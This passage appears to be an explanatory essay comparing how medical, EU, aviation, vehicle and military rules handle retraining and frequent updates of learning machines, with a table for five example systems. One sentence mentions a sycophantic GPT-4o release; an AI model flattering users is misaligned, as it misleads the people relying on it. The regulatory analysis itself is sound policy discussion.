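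Even when a model is frozen, an aircraft maker can collect flight records, train a new version on the ground and apply to install it. Under existing US and European rules, a change that appreciably affects reliability, operating characteristics or airworthiness is "major", and the regulator, or in some cases an organization it has authorized, must approve it before release.

### Software updates for cars

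UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates for road vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. An authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model.

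A manufacturer can change a map colour without further approval, but a change to automatic steering may require the authority to extend the type approval or grant a new one before release. The manufacturer must also keep records of software versions and tell owners about updates. If an update fails partway, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

The regulation defines an update as a package that installs a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. New weights sent from a company's servers would probably qualify. The definition fits less well if a car retrains on its own computer, because then nobody sends a package. The car's software could drift from what its approval describes without the update that normally prompts a check.

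The UN has also been preparing a global regulation for automated driving. In January 2026, a working group agreed on a draft and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft would require an audited safety management system, a safety case for the driving system and monitoring of cars on the road. These requirements are closer to Waymo's readiness review than to a single driving test. A manufacturer would have to keep the safety case accurate as the software changed, so each retraining could require new evidence.

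### Retesting autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change to the system must be verified and tested to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features.

The directive calls for regression tests, automated where feasible, to find new operating states and new ways of moving between them. Operating states include searching, tracking and firing. Each new or revised state needs more testing, and larger changes may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

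This is the plainest retesting rule of the five, and it makes no exception for changes planned in advance. But its focus on operating states suits conventional software better than neural networks. A retrained weapon might still move from searching to tracking to firing in the approved order, but begin to track civilian trucks that resemble military ones. Its list of states would be the same as before, so testers would find the change only if their tests included such trucks.

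### A robot policy updated every five minutes

The robot fleets described earlier received new weights within minutes. Suppose a company used the same method to send updates every five minutes to a surgical robot, a European warehouse arm, an aircraft's taxiing system, a car and an armed vehicle. Each system's policy would go through 288 versions a day.

| Rules | Can the product learn in use? | What triggers a new approval or test? | Updates every five minutes |
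|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, surgical robot | Yes, under an authorized plan | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan | Allowed in principle, if every version passes the planned tests |
| AI Act, warehouse arm | Yes, if high-risk changes are planned and documented | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | No limit on frequency, but every version must comply |
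| Aviation, taxiing system | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance; the FAA wants separate methods | A change that appreciably affects airworthiness | No established route to approval |
| UN R156, car | Not addressed clearly | An update that affects the type approval | Unworkable if updates affect approved driving functions |
| Directive 3000.09, armed vehicle | Not banned outright | Any change after initial operational testing | Every version needs retesting |

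Testing would be the main obstacle for the surgical robot. With a new version every five minutes, even one hour of tests per version would keep 12 test robots running around the clock. The hospital would also need a way to tell surgeons how the robot had changed since their last operation. An FDA reviewer might reasonably object to a patient's safety depending on an update made five minutes earlier.

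A carmaker would have the same problem with the authority that approves its cars. If a review took a week, the fleet would produce 2,016 newer versions before the authority finished reviewing the first. The aircraft developer could gather experience outside passenger service, since the FAA sees experimental aircraft and small drones as places to try AI without the assurance that airlines need. The army could automate many of its regression tests, but would still have to test any new operating state separately.

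The warehouse arm is the easiest case, because its learning policy may not be high-risk. If a fixed controller limits speed and force near people, that controller is the safety component, and the policy only chooses how to pick up packages. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, encourages this design by requiring the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine must not change its settings or rules, even while learning, if this could create a hazard. The Digital Omnibus also amended that regulation, so a robot maker has to read the two laws together.

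This separation doesn't work as well for the other four machines. A fixed controller can stop a car from exceeding a speed limit, but choosing when to cross a junction is itself a safety decision. The most practical solution for these machines is again to train often but release rarely, putting one candidate through the required tests each month or each year. The company would give up immediate correction but could still use everything the fleet had learned.

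### Can a regulator approve behaviour that nobody has seen?

One argument for approving changes in advance is that delay can do harm. If every retraining of the patient monitor needed a new approval, nurses would have to put up with needless alarms while the manufacturer prepared the application and the FDA reviewed it. Some manufacturers would decide that a modest improvement didn't justify applying. A plan lets the regulator examine the retraining method once and then hold every version to the same standard.

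A plan can also make testing more honest, because the manufacturer has to choose its measures and pass marks before it knows how the new version will perform. If sensitivity falls, the manufacturer can't then decide to judge the new version on false alarms instead. OpenAI's reviewers were not bound in this way when they released the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Critics can object that a plan specifies measurements rather than behaviour, and that an average can hide worse performance in one category. If the retrained monitor detected 20 fewer episodes in patients with a rare heart condition and 20 more in everyone else, its overall sensitivity wouldn't change and it could still pass.

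The FDA anticipates part of this problem by asking how the manufacturer will notice changes in particular groups of patients. But a plan can set minimums only for groups and habits that someone has thought of. It could set a separate minimum for the heart condition, for example, if someone suspected that the condition mattered and hospitals recorded which patients had it.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It believes that most changes to what a device is for would be too difficult to assess in advance, and that some changes don't belong in any plan.

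In its broadest form, though, the objection would also rule out ordinary approvals, since a frozen network has untested behaviour too. The important difference arises after approval, when a million uneventful hours with a frozen model are evidence about the model still in service. If the model changes every five minutes, most of those hours are evidence about earlier versions, and they support the current version only to the extent that the limits and tests have kept it similar.

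Limits on actions answer the objection better than limits on average performance. A regulator can approve a maximum speed near people without foreseeing how a retrained arm will grip a bag, because a fixed controller can enforce the limit. No such controller exists for the patient monitor, whose dangerous failure is not sounding an alarm when one is needed, because software that could reliably detect missed alarms would itself be a better monitor.

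The frequency of a product's changes therefore matters as much as their size. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer noticed that its retrained monitor could predict instability, although the plan didn't test for this. Monthly updates give people time to study how a new version differs from the old one, including in ways that no pass mark covers. With 288 updates a day, only software could make the comparison, and it would report only the differences it was programmed to measure.
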